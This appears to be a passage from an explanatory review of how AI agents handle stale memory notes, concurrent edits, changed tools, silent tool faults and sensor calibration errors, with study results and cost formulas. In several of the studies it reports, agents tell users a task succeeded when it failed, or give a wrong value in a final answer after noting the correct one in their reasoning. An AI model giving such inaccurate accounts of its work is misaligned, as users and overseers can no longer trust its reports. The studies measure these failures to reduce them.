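The zeros for checking the required facts depend on someone having listed all of those facts. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that weren't on the list, and the method let all five through. In one, an agent deleted a file that another job had just started to use. The version check stopped three of the five but missed this one, because the database used a separate table to record who was using the file, and the file's own version number had not changed.

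The software should keep track of the version number instead of relying on the model to supply it. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the model, in 43.7% of its proposals the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. In 14.7% of its attempts, the wrong number happened to match the new version, and the system accepted an unsafe write that it should have blocked. When the software recorded the version at the time of the read, there were no unsafe writes in the same test.

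The wording of a rejection also affects what the agent does next. In a test where no retry was safe, four small models retried after 48.2% of rejections when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown an old copy of the record. They retried after 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value.

### Locks and notifications

To prevent conflicts, an agent can lock a record before reading it, so that no one else can change the record until the agent has finished. This works well in databases, where a transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent may keep others waiting for minutes while the model generates text. Agents can also block each other permanently, which is called a deadlock. For example, one agent may have locked the settings file and need the price list, while another has locked the price list and needs the settings file.

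Lyu and colleagues compared the options on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. Agents without coordination were fast, but only 13% of their runs ended correctly. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the agents finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after another. Another standard method lets agents work freely but restarts an agent if something it read has changed. This was 7% slower than working one after another and used 83% more tokens, because every restart discarded minutes of work.

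*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) still recommends locks when wasting a model call is worse than missing a turn, because an agent that fails to get the lock can drop the operation before it has spent much on the model. The paper also found a weakness in systems that check only writes. In 3 of 100 runs, one agent read a support ticket and passed its decision on to others while the ticket's author was still revising it. The agent never wrote to the shared records, so the system had no write to check.

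Change notifications let agents keep working and tell them when something they have read changes. In Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent, the model then judges whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. If two writes happened in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in the right order. Agents finished the ten workloads 1.4 times as fast as they would have by running one after another, with correctness within 5% of that baseline, but used 15% more tokens. CoAgent seems to avoid much of the weakness of the plain alerts in the Concord experiment, which named a file and left the agent to work out what to do. But it still depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification was relevant. Each tool also needs a way to undo its actions, which is easy for a change to a settings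 file but impossible for an email that someone has already read.

Lyu and colleagues describe a case in which two agents were working on a live cluster, a group of machines running several services. Agent A listed the services running a faulty software version and found three. Agent B, which was preparing a trial copy of one of them, looked up the version in use and gave the copy the same one. Agent A then repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the fault and was due to receive real traffic at the next release. Separate version numbers for each service would not have stopped either agent, because they had never written to the same service. A check on the list itself would have caught the problem, because the list had grown by one since agent A read it.

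## Stale notes carried from one task to the next

An agent that has worked out how to do something can save the result as a note and reuse it in later tasks. Notes save money and make the agent more consistent. When Ren and Zhang had agents attempt the same tasks six times, an agent with notes succeeded in 83.4% of its last three attempts, compared with 72.4% for an agent that started from scratch each time. Each success also cost less than half as much. Coding assistants keep notes for similar reasons. In March 2026, GitHub turned on Copilot Memory by default for Pro and Pro+ subscribers so that they would spend less time re-explaining their code (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

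An agent normally loses its tool results when a task ends, but a note can last for months, so the fact it records has more time to change. Many memory systems update a note when they receive new information, such as a correction from the user. If the fact changes in a database and nobody tells the agent, nothing prompts the update.

Ren and Zhang describe a user who asks an agent to reimburse a friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo, and supplies a phone number. The agent looks up the number in the user's contacts, finds the email address of the matching Venmo account, sends the money and saves the address in a note. Later the number passes to a different contact. When the user makes the same request again, the agent uses its note instead of repeating the lookup, and the money goes to a stranger. Phone companies disconnect about 35 million US numbers each year and make them available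 to new customers, according to *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2018), a notice from the telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

### The same tasks with and without a change

Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld (November 2026) to measure the harm from such notes. It contains 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, email, messages and files. The agent attempts each task six times, and the apps' data reset before every attempt, so only the agent's notes carry over. In one version of each task, the data stay the same throughout. In the other, a fact that determines the right answer changes after the third attempt, and the agent receives no sign of the change.

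Agents with notes also improve with practice, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Ren and Zhang therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the trend in the unchanged worlds from the trend in the changed ones. On the 700 main tasks, the agent with ordinary notes fell from 78.4% to 18.4% in the changed worlds, a loss of 60.0 points. In the unchanged worlds it rose from 78.6% to 83.4%, a gain of 4.8 points. It would presumably have made the same gain in the changed worlds if the fact had stayed the same, so the change lowered its score by 60.0 + 4.8 = 64.8 points. For an agent without notes, the same calculation gives a loss of only 2.8 points.

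After the change, the agent gave the old answer in all 1,260 cases where it had previously answered the question correctly. Some tasks required an action, such as a payment or a text message. In 849 attempts at these tasks after the change, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target 143 times, and the agent without notes once. The agent with notes still completed more of the action tasks (43.3% compared with 37.1%), so the success rate alone would not have shown the misdirected payments and messages.

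StaleWorld doesn't show how often notes go stale in practice, since the experimenters changed a decisive fact in every task. When they changed only unrelated data, ordinary notes worked as well as before. The main results come from one mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, though a smaller test with a second Qwen model showed the same pattern.

### Storing a check with the note

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each note together with the facts it depends on and a way to look them up again. They call this a derivation certificate. It consists of pairs (f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂) and so on, where each f is a read-only query and each v is the value it returned when the agent wrote the note. Before the agent reuses the note, a program runs the queries again and accepts the note only if

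f₁(now) = v₁, f₂(now) = v₂, …

For the payment, the program looks up the phone number and compares the contact and email address with the stored ones. If they differ, the agent discards the note and does the task from scratch. The check takes little compute because it doesn't use the language model.

A full check covers every piece of data that the answer depends on. If none of those data have changed, the answer can't have changed either, so a full check never accepts a stale note. But it can take many reads. To confirm which song in a library has the most plays, a full check has to read the play count of every song. Ren and Zhang's partial check reads only the list of songs and the counts of the top three. It catches a change among those three, or a song that someone has added or removed, but it misses a song that jumps from fortieth place to first. When they made such jumps in 18 ranking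 tasks, the partial check missed all 18 and the full check caught all 18, but the full check needed 27.6 reads on average instead of 8.8.

The table compares the three agents on the last three attempts at the main tasks. Cost is an index that combines tool calls, model calls and tokens, and the last column shows the number of actions after a change.

| Agent | Success, no change (%) | Success, fact changed (%) | Cost per success, no change | Cost per success, fact changed | Actions on the wrong target |
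|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 72.4 | 68.9 | 207 | 219 | 1 |
| Ordinary notes | 83.4 | 18.4 | 83 | 379 | 143 |
| Notes with stored checks | 80.7 | 70.6 | 87 | 163 | 1 |

The stored checks removed most of the harm notes caused after a change, while keeping most of their benefit when nothing had changed. On the first attempt after the change, they rejected all 537 notes that had become invalid. In a separate test that changed only unrelated data, none of 3,271 checks rejected a note that was still correct.

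People had written these checks by hand for known types of task. Ren and Zhang also had the model write its own checks for 87 tasks of unfamiliar types, and it produced a usable check for 54 of them. After a change, the agent using the model's checks succeeded 55.9% of the time, about the same as an agent without notes (55.2%), and its cost per success was 23% lower. An agent with ordinary notes succeeded 36.8% of the time. Three of the model's checks accepted a stale note because they left out a fact that mattered.

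Even a full check can't detect a change that nobody has recorded. In StaleWorld, the contact list changes as soon as the phone number does, but the FCC points out that in practice people who change numbers may not tell everyone who has the old one.

Deleting notes after a fixed time is simpler, but a good time limit is hard to choose. Ren and Zhang tried limits of two, three and four attempts on 49 tasks in which facts changed at irregular moments. After a change, agents succeeded 66–70% of the time, compared with 89% when they used a version of the stored checks that also told them what had changed. The shortest limit made agents redo a lot of work unnecessarily and still let some stale notes through.

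GitHub uses both methods. Its coding assistant stores each note with references to the lines of code that support it and checks those lines just before using the note. GitHub chose this over a separate service to keep all notes up to date because useful facts are hard to find but easy to verify (GitHub, 2026). Notes also expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026).

### Trusting, checking or solving again

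An agent with a note can trust it, check it first, or ignore it and solve the task again. Ren and Zhang compare the expected costs of these choices. Let s be the cost of solving the task, c the cost of a check, r the cost of reusing the note, p the probability that the noted fact has changed, and L the loss from acting on a stale note. Suppose s = 10, c = 1, r = 0.5 and p = 5%, and the check catches every change.

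| Choice | Expected cost | If an error costs 200 | If an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the note | r + pL | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Check it first | c + (1 − p)r + ps | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Solve again | s | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the penalty for an error is 200, trusting the note is the worst choice, even though the note is right 95% of the time. When the penalty is 10, trusting the note is the best choice, because checking it would add more to the total penalty than it would remove.

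Setting the first two formulas equal gives the point at which checking becomes worthwhile:

L = c/p + s − r = 20 + 10 − 0.5 = 29.5.

The probability of a change is usually a guess, but it rarely needs to be accurate when an error would cause a large loss. If that loss is 10,000 times the effort of checking, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability of a change is above about 0.01%.

An agent should therefore decide whether to check a note based on what it is about to do as well as the note's age. It can use a saved email address in a draft that the user will read before sending. Before it sends money to that address, it should look up the recipient again, because the user may not be able to get the money back. If no check is available, solving again has a slightly lower loss than trusting the note in this example (10 compared with 10.5). The information can also change in the short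 gap between a check and the action, and an agent can close that gap only with a conditional write or a lock.

The check should also be more thorough when the possible loss is larger. Suppose a partial check costs 1 but misses a tenth of all changes, while a full check costs 3 and misses none. If an error costs 200, the partial check is better, with an expected cost of 2.9 compared with 4.0 for the full check. If an error costs 1,000, the full check is better, because its expected cost is still 4.0 while that of the partial check rises to 6.9.

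Checking stops being useful when it takes nearly as much work as solving the task again. With the numbers above, that happens once a check takes more than about 9 units of work. In a simulation by Ren and Zhang, this happened with answers that depended on many facts, because checking every fact took as much work as computing the answer.

Agents don't always check inherited notes when they should, even if they can. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), each note linked to the record it came from. If a newer record had replaced that one, a single request returned both. The link remained correct after the note went stale, so it didn't show that the note was out of date. According to the summary of this study in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents allowed two checks rarely looked up the record that mattered, while those allowed four did so in 88.7% of cases.

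### Notes about how a tool works

Agents also remember how to use their tools, and a tool can change without producing an error. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in the "attendees" field. The service then renames the field "guests". On the next task, the agent receives an up-to-date description of the tool but still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so it saves a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

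The experiment covered six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, and seven such changes. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is highest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, mostly by guessing right. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with the old version lowered it to 23%.

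With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded on 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and agents with outdated experience on 26–49%. The gap arose mainly because experienced agents stopped looking things up. When only the documentation gave the field names, every agent without experience searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of agents with experience did so, whether or not their experience was still valid.

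These results come from agents that still had the earlier task in their conversation. Outdated written notes lowered success by 20 to 30 points compared with valid ones, while an outdated conversation lowered it by 53. The drop was smaller with notes perhaps because agents that had them searched the documentation more often. Recording the tool's version number in the notes helped only a little.

Telling the agent to read the documentation raised success from 46% to 99% when the instruction was next to the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. It also couldn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling the agent to read back what it had saved and correct any mistakes raised success in both cases, from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. Reading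 back more than doubled the number of model calls compared with an agent whose experience was valid. It also works only for actions the agent can undo, such as creating a meeting with no participants, and not for actions like paying a stranger.

*ScrambleToolBench*, which counts calls to outdated commands, also compared agents with and without notes. It gives 28 commands meaningless names and reassigns seven of the names between tasks. The agent with notes keeps a list of what each command does and can update it at every step. The table shows the results over 20 runs of five tasks each.

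| Model | Outdated calls per task, no notes | Outdated calls per task, with notes | Runs completed, no notes (%) | Runs completed, with notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35 | 60 |

Notes reduced two models' outdated calls by almost half or more, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more of them with notes. *ScrambleToolBench* suggests that a model that updates its notes badly can keep using the old names. The notes still seem to have helped Claude overall, since it completed 12 of the 20 runs with them and only 7 without. How well a model maintains its notes probably matters more than whether it has them. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that the names had changed again, so it deleted its old table of commands but kept its notes on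 the task.

### Knowing about a change and acting on it

In a conversation, the user often does reveal a change, but only indirectly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed the two remarks far apart in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question:

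- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a question with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an open request, such as a commute plan for this week.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses. CUPMem is a memory system that Chao and colleagues built.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
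|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but it accepted the same fact in most questions that assumed it was still true. Models also did worse when the change affected the old fact only indirectly, as the broken leg affects the commute, than when both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives.

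As soon as new information arrives, CUPMem keeps each old note, replaces it, marks it as stale or marks the current state as unknown. This greatly improved GPT-4o mini's answers to the first two kinds of question. But the model still handled only 37.5% of open requests correctly, so it often failed to act on the new fact even when it recognised that the old note was outdated. Another memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new remark for about two-thirds of the open requests, but 79% of the responses in those cases failed.

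Open requests are difficult partly because a response can depend on an old fact without stating it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) describes a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. A list of Seattle outings is wrong even without stating that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked draft responses for outdated assumptions, it found 88% of them in answers to direct questions and all of them in answers with a false premise, but only 38% in responses to open requests.

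Sun and He therefore added a check that tests whether the draft fits each fact that has changed. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, their full system raised the overall score on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%, and the score on open requests from 56% to 78%. It also rewrote about 80% of responses when nothing had changed, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that made only corrections rewrote 3% of those responses and still scored 72.3%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system didn't improve accuracy.

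## Whether agents notice a wrong value that looks normal

A wrong value can look exactly like a correct one, so an agent can detect the error only if the value conflicts with other information. For example, an agent that gets a count of 40 boxes in the east room from a stock service might notice a mistake if the room has space for only 30, or if an earlier result listed 12.

### A broken calculator

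*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version of this problem by giving five language models arithmetic questions such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with the output of a deliberately broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. Models often copied it and made up a justification, even for questions they could answer without a calculator. A warning that the tool can sometimes be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 scored 86% without the warning and gained 3 points with it.

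The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's result. GPT-4 judged 91–97% of results correctly, depending on the prompt, and the larger models rejected most wrong results even for problems they could not solve. Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the numerical size of the error. For example, changing 1000 to 999 alters more characters than changing it to 9000, even though the numerical error is much smaller.

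In that test, Sun and colleagues asked the models to judge one result at a time. But an agent in the middle of a task is carrying out a plan, and nobody asks it whether the latest result is right.

### One fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan tested agents under those conditions in October 2026, using 24 tasks in simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking site. Software between the agent and the services introduced one fault per run: a timeout, a tool reported as unavailable, a parameter rejected as if its name had changed, or a wrong value. To create a wrong value, the software let the call succeed and then altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. Because it did this only once per run, a second call would have returned the correct value.

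The six models were a reasoning version and a standard version from each of three families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They completed 1,920 runs, and 1,694 counted. In the rest, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Another language model read what the agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told which runs contained a fault, and its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample.

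| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem (%) | Final state matched a fault-free run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Error: tool unavailable | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Error: unknown parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of all runs with an error message, compared with 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. If they raised false alarms at that rate in all runs, they noticed the wrong value itself in only about 44% of the runs without a false alarm ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). The same calculation gives 88% for error messages.

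Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than the standard models from the same families, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model more with finding another course of action than with checking a value. Some of the difference in noticing may also come from the measure, which counts only what the agent wrote and so misses problems that a model noticed but didn't mention. The difference was clearest for Qwen3 and could be due to chance for DeepSeek.

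In a further test with the two Claude models, the prompt also included an instruction to check briefly whether each result was what the agent expected. The instruction had no measurable effect. The agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without it and 59.6% with it.

The last column of the table can understate the harm from wrong values, because it compares the state of the simulated services and ignores what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it leaves the account unchanged, so the run can still count as a recovery. By this measure, only an unavailable tool clearly lowered recovery. The 60.4% for wrong values is not clearly a drop, because models vary from run to run and two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

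### Why recovery rates differ so much

Other experiments have found both much lower and much higher recovery rates. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze, a test of 400 tasks that each require a chain of calls to simulated tools. A fault affects either the first call to a tool or every call, and may or may not produce an error message. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route or, when no route exists, stops and says so. The table shows average recovery rates for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

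| When the fault occurs | Recovery with an error message (%) | Recovery without one (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4 | 27.7 | 53.8 |
| Every call | 38.1 | 17.6 | 20.5 |

The average gap is 37 percentage points. The paper's summary reports this as a drop of "around 37%", but the drop is about 62% relative to the recovery rate with error messages. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because agents rarely recover from them even when they receive an error message.

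*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found that agents recovered much more often. The experimenters took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 altered runs, agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of those judged. In 54.8%, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluent text was wrong.

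The later tool calls returned genuine results, which probably explains much of this success. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied this factor directly, also with HotpotQA, by changing only what the tool returned and keeping the agent and its prompt the same. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B and measure, from 0 to 100, how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

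| What the tool returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence throughout | 44.8 |
| Misleading evidence early on, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong evidence on a related topic throughout | 9.5 |
| Passages from the wrong pages throughout | 4.7 |

One early error did the agent little harm, but a tool that was always wrong was much worse than no tool. Wrong evidence was also much worse than none for the more capable GPT-4o, which scored 65.8 with correct evidence, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with passages from the wrong pages.

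Correct results from later calls can't be the whole explanation. ToolMaze's temporary faults also disappear after one call, yet agents recovered from only 27.7% of those that came without an error message. Each step in ToolMaze uses the output of earlier ones, so an agent usually won't request a value again unless it suspects the value is wrong. When an agent researches a HotpotQA question, its next search may return the right fact even if it hasn't noticed the error. That would also explain why so many agents recovered without mentioning the error.

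The choice of questions also matters. The ICML experiment started from successful runs, so it excluded questions that were too hard for the agent. A model may also remember the facts needed to answer HotpotQA questions, whereas ToolMaze uses simulated data and does not let agents replace a tool result with their own knowledge.

Agents in ToolMaze recovered best when a task offered a simple substitute for the failed tool. They did worse when no substitute existed or when the task had several branches with many possible routes.

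The importance of the altered value does not seem to explain the rest. Kraishan altered whatever an early call returned, so some of the wrong values may have been irrelevant to the result. But the ICML experiment altered only results that the answer depended on, and most agents still recovered. A wrong value that the answer depends on probably does lasting harm mainly when nothing later in the task replaces it.

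### Noticing the error and reporting it anyway

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the part of each tool result that mattered to the answer, and recorded which questions each model could answer without a tool.

| Tool | Agent used the wrong content (%) | Same, on questions it got right without the tool (%) |
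|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |

All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading altered search results. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems on its own but accepted the wrong output on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned 33–40% of their correct answers.

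Agents did not always miss the error. They often called the tool again when its results were wrong, which suggests they had doubts. In some cases they questioned the value in their written reasoning and even stated the correct one, but still gave the wrong value in their final answer without a warning. As with documents, a model can trust a tool's output over its own correct belief.

Models that interpret images make the same mistake. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could call tools to read text or find objects in a picture. They asked it for its best answer just before and just after each call. In 43 of the 309 cases (13.9%) where the agent had been right and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer. This is a rough estimate, because a language model judged whether the tools were right, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the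 cases.

The effect was much larger in a controlled test. When a message falsely reported that a visible object had not been detected, the model gave an average probability of 14% that the object was there, compared with 99% when the message was correct. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the average only to 46%. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small program to predict which tool calls were worth making. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 without lowering average accuracy.

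Instructions worked better in some other experiments. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify results reduced their use of wrong content from all three tools. In ToolMaze, the warning that tools might fail raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a temporary quiet fault from 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. That prompt explained what to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and allowed the agent to stop and report a failure, whereas the instruction that had no effect on the Claude Haiku models was a single line. ToolMaze's faults also included impossible values and contradictions, which are easier to recognise than a number 20% too high.

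### Checks outside the model

Software can also check each result before the agent uses it. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that learns rules from runs without faults. It might learn that a price is always positive, that an order's status is one of a few words, or that two amounts always have the same relation. If a result breaks a rule, the program passes it to the agent with a warning that names the broken rule and lists tools that could do the same job.

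On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, the warnings raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most of this improvement seems to have come from the list of other tools. In a separate test, agents that received the warning without the list did no better than agents that received no warning.

The program flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and 1.39% of correct results. Even so, many of its warnings would be false in a system that rarely fails. If one result in 100 is wrong, the share of warnings that are justified is

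0.01 × 0.796 / (0.01 × 0.796 + 0.99 × 0.0139) ≈ 37%.

The program also did worse on faults that someone had modelled on real incidents without seeing its rules, catching about 46% of them. It found 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about numbers or fields, but only 6 of 27 in which the wrong content was inside plausible text. It also misses any wrong value that satisfies every rule, such as a stock count of 40 when the true count is 12.

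A stronger check uses an invariant, a relation that must hold whenever a tool works correctly. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, applied such checks to online databases. They sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one as if nothing were wrong. For example, a gene database ignored a misnamed search filter and returned a plausible-looking count of 37,885 instead of 1,567.

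To test a count of records that meet conditions A and B, their software sends two more queries and checks that

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number the service returns.

Suppose the east room holds 120 boxes, of which 8 are damaged. When queried for the number of damaged boxes, undamaged boxes and all boxes, a working service returns 8, 112 and 120, and the check confirms that the first two add up to the third. If the service ignores the condition "damaged", it returns 120 to all three queries, and the check fails because 120 + 120 is not 120. But if the service also counts 7 boxes with the status "damaged, now repaired" as damaged, it returns 15 and 105, which still add up to 120, so the check passes although the count is wrong.

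Dip and colleagues then compared ways of responding to a failed check. Seven open models answered questions about a catalogue that returned the same wrong count every time they queried it.

| What the software did | Wrong answers with a fault (%) | Correct answers without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 84.9 |
| Made every call twice and used the second result | 74.4 | 88.3 |
| Warned the agent when the check failed | 70.1 | 86.3 |
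| Warned it and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 83.5 |
| Withheld counts that failed the check | 1.7 | 84.9 |

A warning alone hardly helped, and the agents usually still reported the suspect number. Among newer models, the warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but the related models Terra and Luna still answered wrongly more than half the time.

Withholding the number mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. With a fault present, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, partly because some faults had left the count unchanged. In a test without a model on six new types of fault, the checking software gave a wrong count on 24.5% of all tasks, compared with 61.1% without the check. The errors that remained with the check all came from cases in which the faulty counts still added up.

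Repeating a call is the simplest check, and it works well if the fault is temporary. On ToolMaze's one-time faults, making every call twice gave a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for Dip and colleagues' system. But it can't catch a wrong value that comes back on every call, such as an outdated cached copy that has not expired. It is also dangerous for calls that do more than read data. In their test, it repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run.

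A second tool can expose an error that repeats, but a disagreement between two tools or two sensors shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between tools is weak evidence if both use the same faulty data. Dip and colleagues had their software recount the records by another route. It found the right number in 57.3% of cases with the faults they had designed it to handle, but on the six new types of fault, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified.

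Agents handle visible errors much better than silent failures, and some silent failures can be turned into visible errors. In a test on nine real services, the documentation gave one filter the wrong name, and the open models reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. When software checked each request against the service's published list of parameters and rejected unknown names, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. This check could not catch a wrong value under a correct name. One service silently ignored dates in the wrong format, and with only the parameter check, every answer in that test was wrong.

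## How sensor calibration errors enter and spread

A sensor, like a faulty web service, can return a wrong value without an error message. The warehouse's scale, for example, reads 2 kg too high.

### What a reading contains

Engineers often describe a sensor with a simple model:

reading = scale × true value + bias + noise.

Here "scale" is a multiplier that should equal 1. Bias is a constant error, and noise is a random error that changes from one reading to the next and averages to zero.

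Calibrating a sensor means measuring two known quantities with it to work out two unknowns, its scale factor and its bias. Suppose a weighing scale shows 2.0 kg when it is empty and 12.5 kg under a 10 kg standard weight. The bias is 2.0 kg and the scale factor is (12.5 − 2.0)/10 = 1.05. If the scale later shows 23 kg, the true weight is (23 − 2)/1.05 = 20 kg. Pressing the zero button would remove only the bias, so the scale would show 21 kg for the same load, and the remaining error would grow with the load.

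A stored calibration can also go out of date, as an agent's notes can, because of drift. Drift is a bias that changes slowly. A scale whose error grows by 10 g a day reads 2 kg too high after 200 days, although its readings hardly change from one day to the next.

Wear and temperature often cause gradual errors. A worn spring stretches further under the same load, which raises the scale factor. A scale zeroed on a cold morning may read too high in the afternoon heat. Knocks and faulty repairs cause sudden errors. If a technician zeroes a repaired scale while a 3 kg tray is still on it, the scale reads 3 kg too low once the tray is gone.

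Cameras and radars also need extrinsic calibration, a record of the sensor's position and angle relative to the robot, the vehicle or another sensor. Software uses this record to convert "40 cm in front of the camera" into a target position for the robot's arm. If a forklift bumps the camera and turns it by 1°, the pictures stay sharp but the record is wrong.

### Why bias is worse than noise

Averaging reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard error of σ/√n.

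Suppose the true value is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias is 0.5. After 100 readings, the standard error is 0.1, and the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus about 0.2. The average will be close to 10.5, so the interval runs from roughly 10.3 to 10.7 and excludes the true value. The table shows results for other numbers of readings. The typical error after n readings is √(bias² + σ²/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

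| Readings averaged | 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.96 | 92% | 1.12 |
| 4 | ±0.98 | 83% | 0.71 |
| 25 | ±0.39 | 29% | 0.54 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.1% | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | practically zero | 0.50 |

With a single reading, the noise in this example matters more than the bias. More readings improve the estimate only until nearly all the remaining error is bias. The interval keeps shrinking even then, so a system that assumes its sensor is unbiased becomes increasingly overconfident.

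A constant bias does not affect the difference between two readings. The scale under shelf 4 showed 4.0 kg before the colleague took the box at 11:00 and 2.0 kg afterwards. Both readings contain the same 2 kg error, so the difference is correct. A system asked whether anyone had removed a box could therefore have answered correctly, even though the same sensor gave it a false count.

### How angle errors grow with distance

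If the record places a camera 2 cm too far to the left, every object the camera detects will also appear 2 cm too far to the left. An error in the recorded angle has a larger effect on distant objects:

sideways error = distance × tan(angle error).

| Distance | 0.5° error | 1° error | 3° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 cm | 1.7 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 10 m | 9 cm | 17 cm | 52 cm |
| 50 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m | 2.6 m |
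| 100 m | 0.87 m | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

An error of 3° can make a car 50 m ahead appear to be in the wrong lane. A check at close range could easily miss a smaller error, since 1° shifts the apparent position of an object 1 m away by less than 2 cm.

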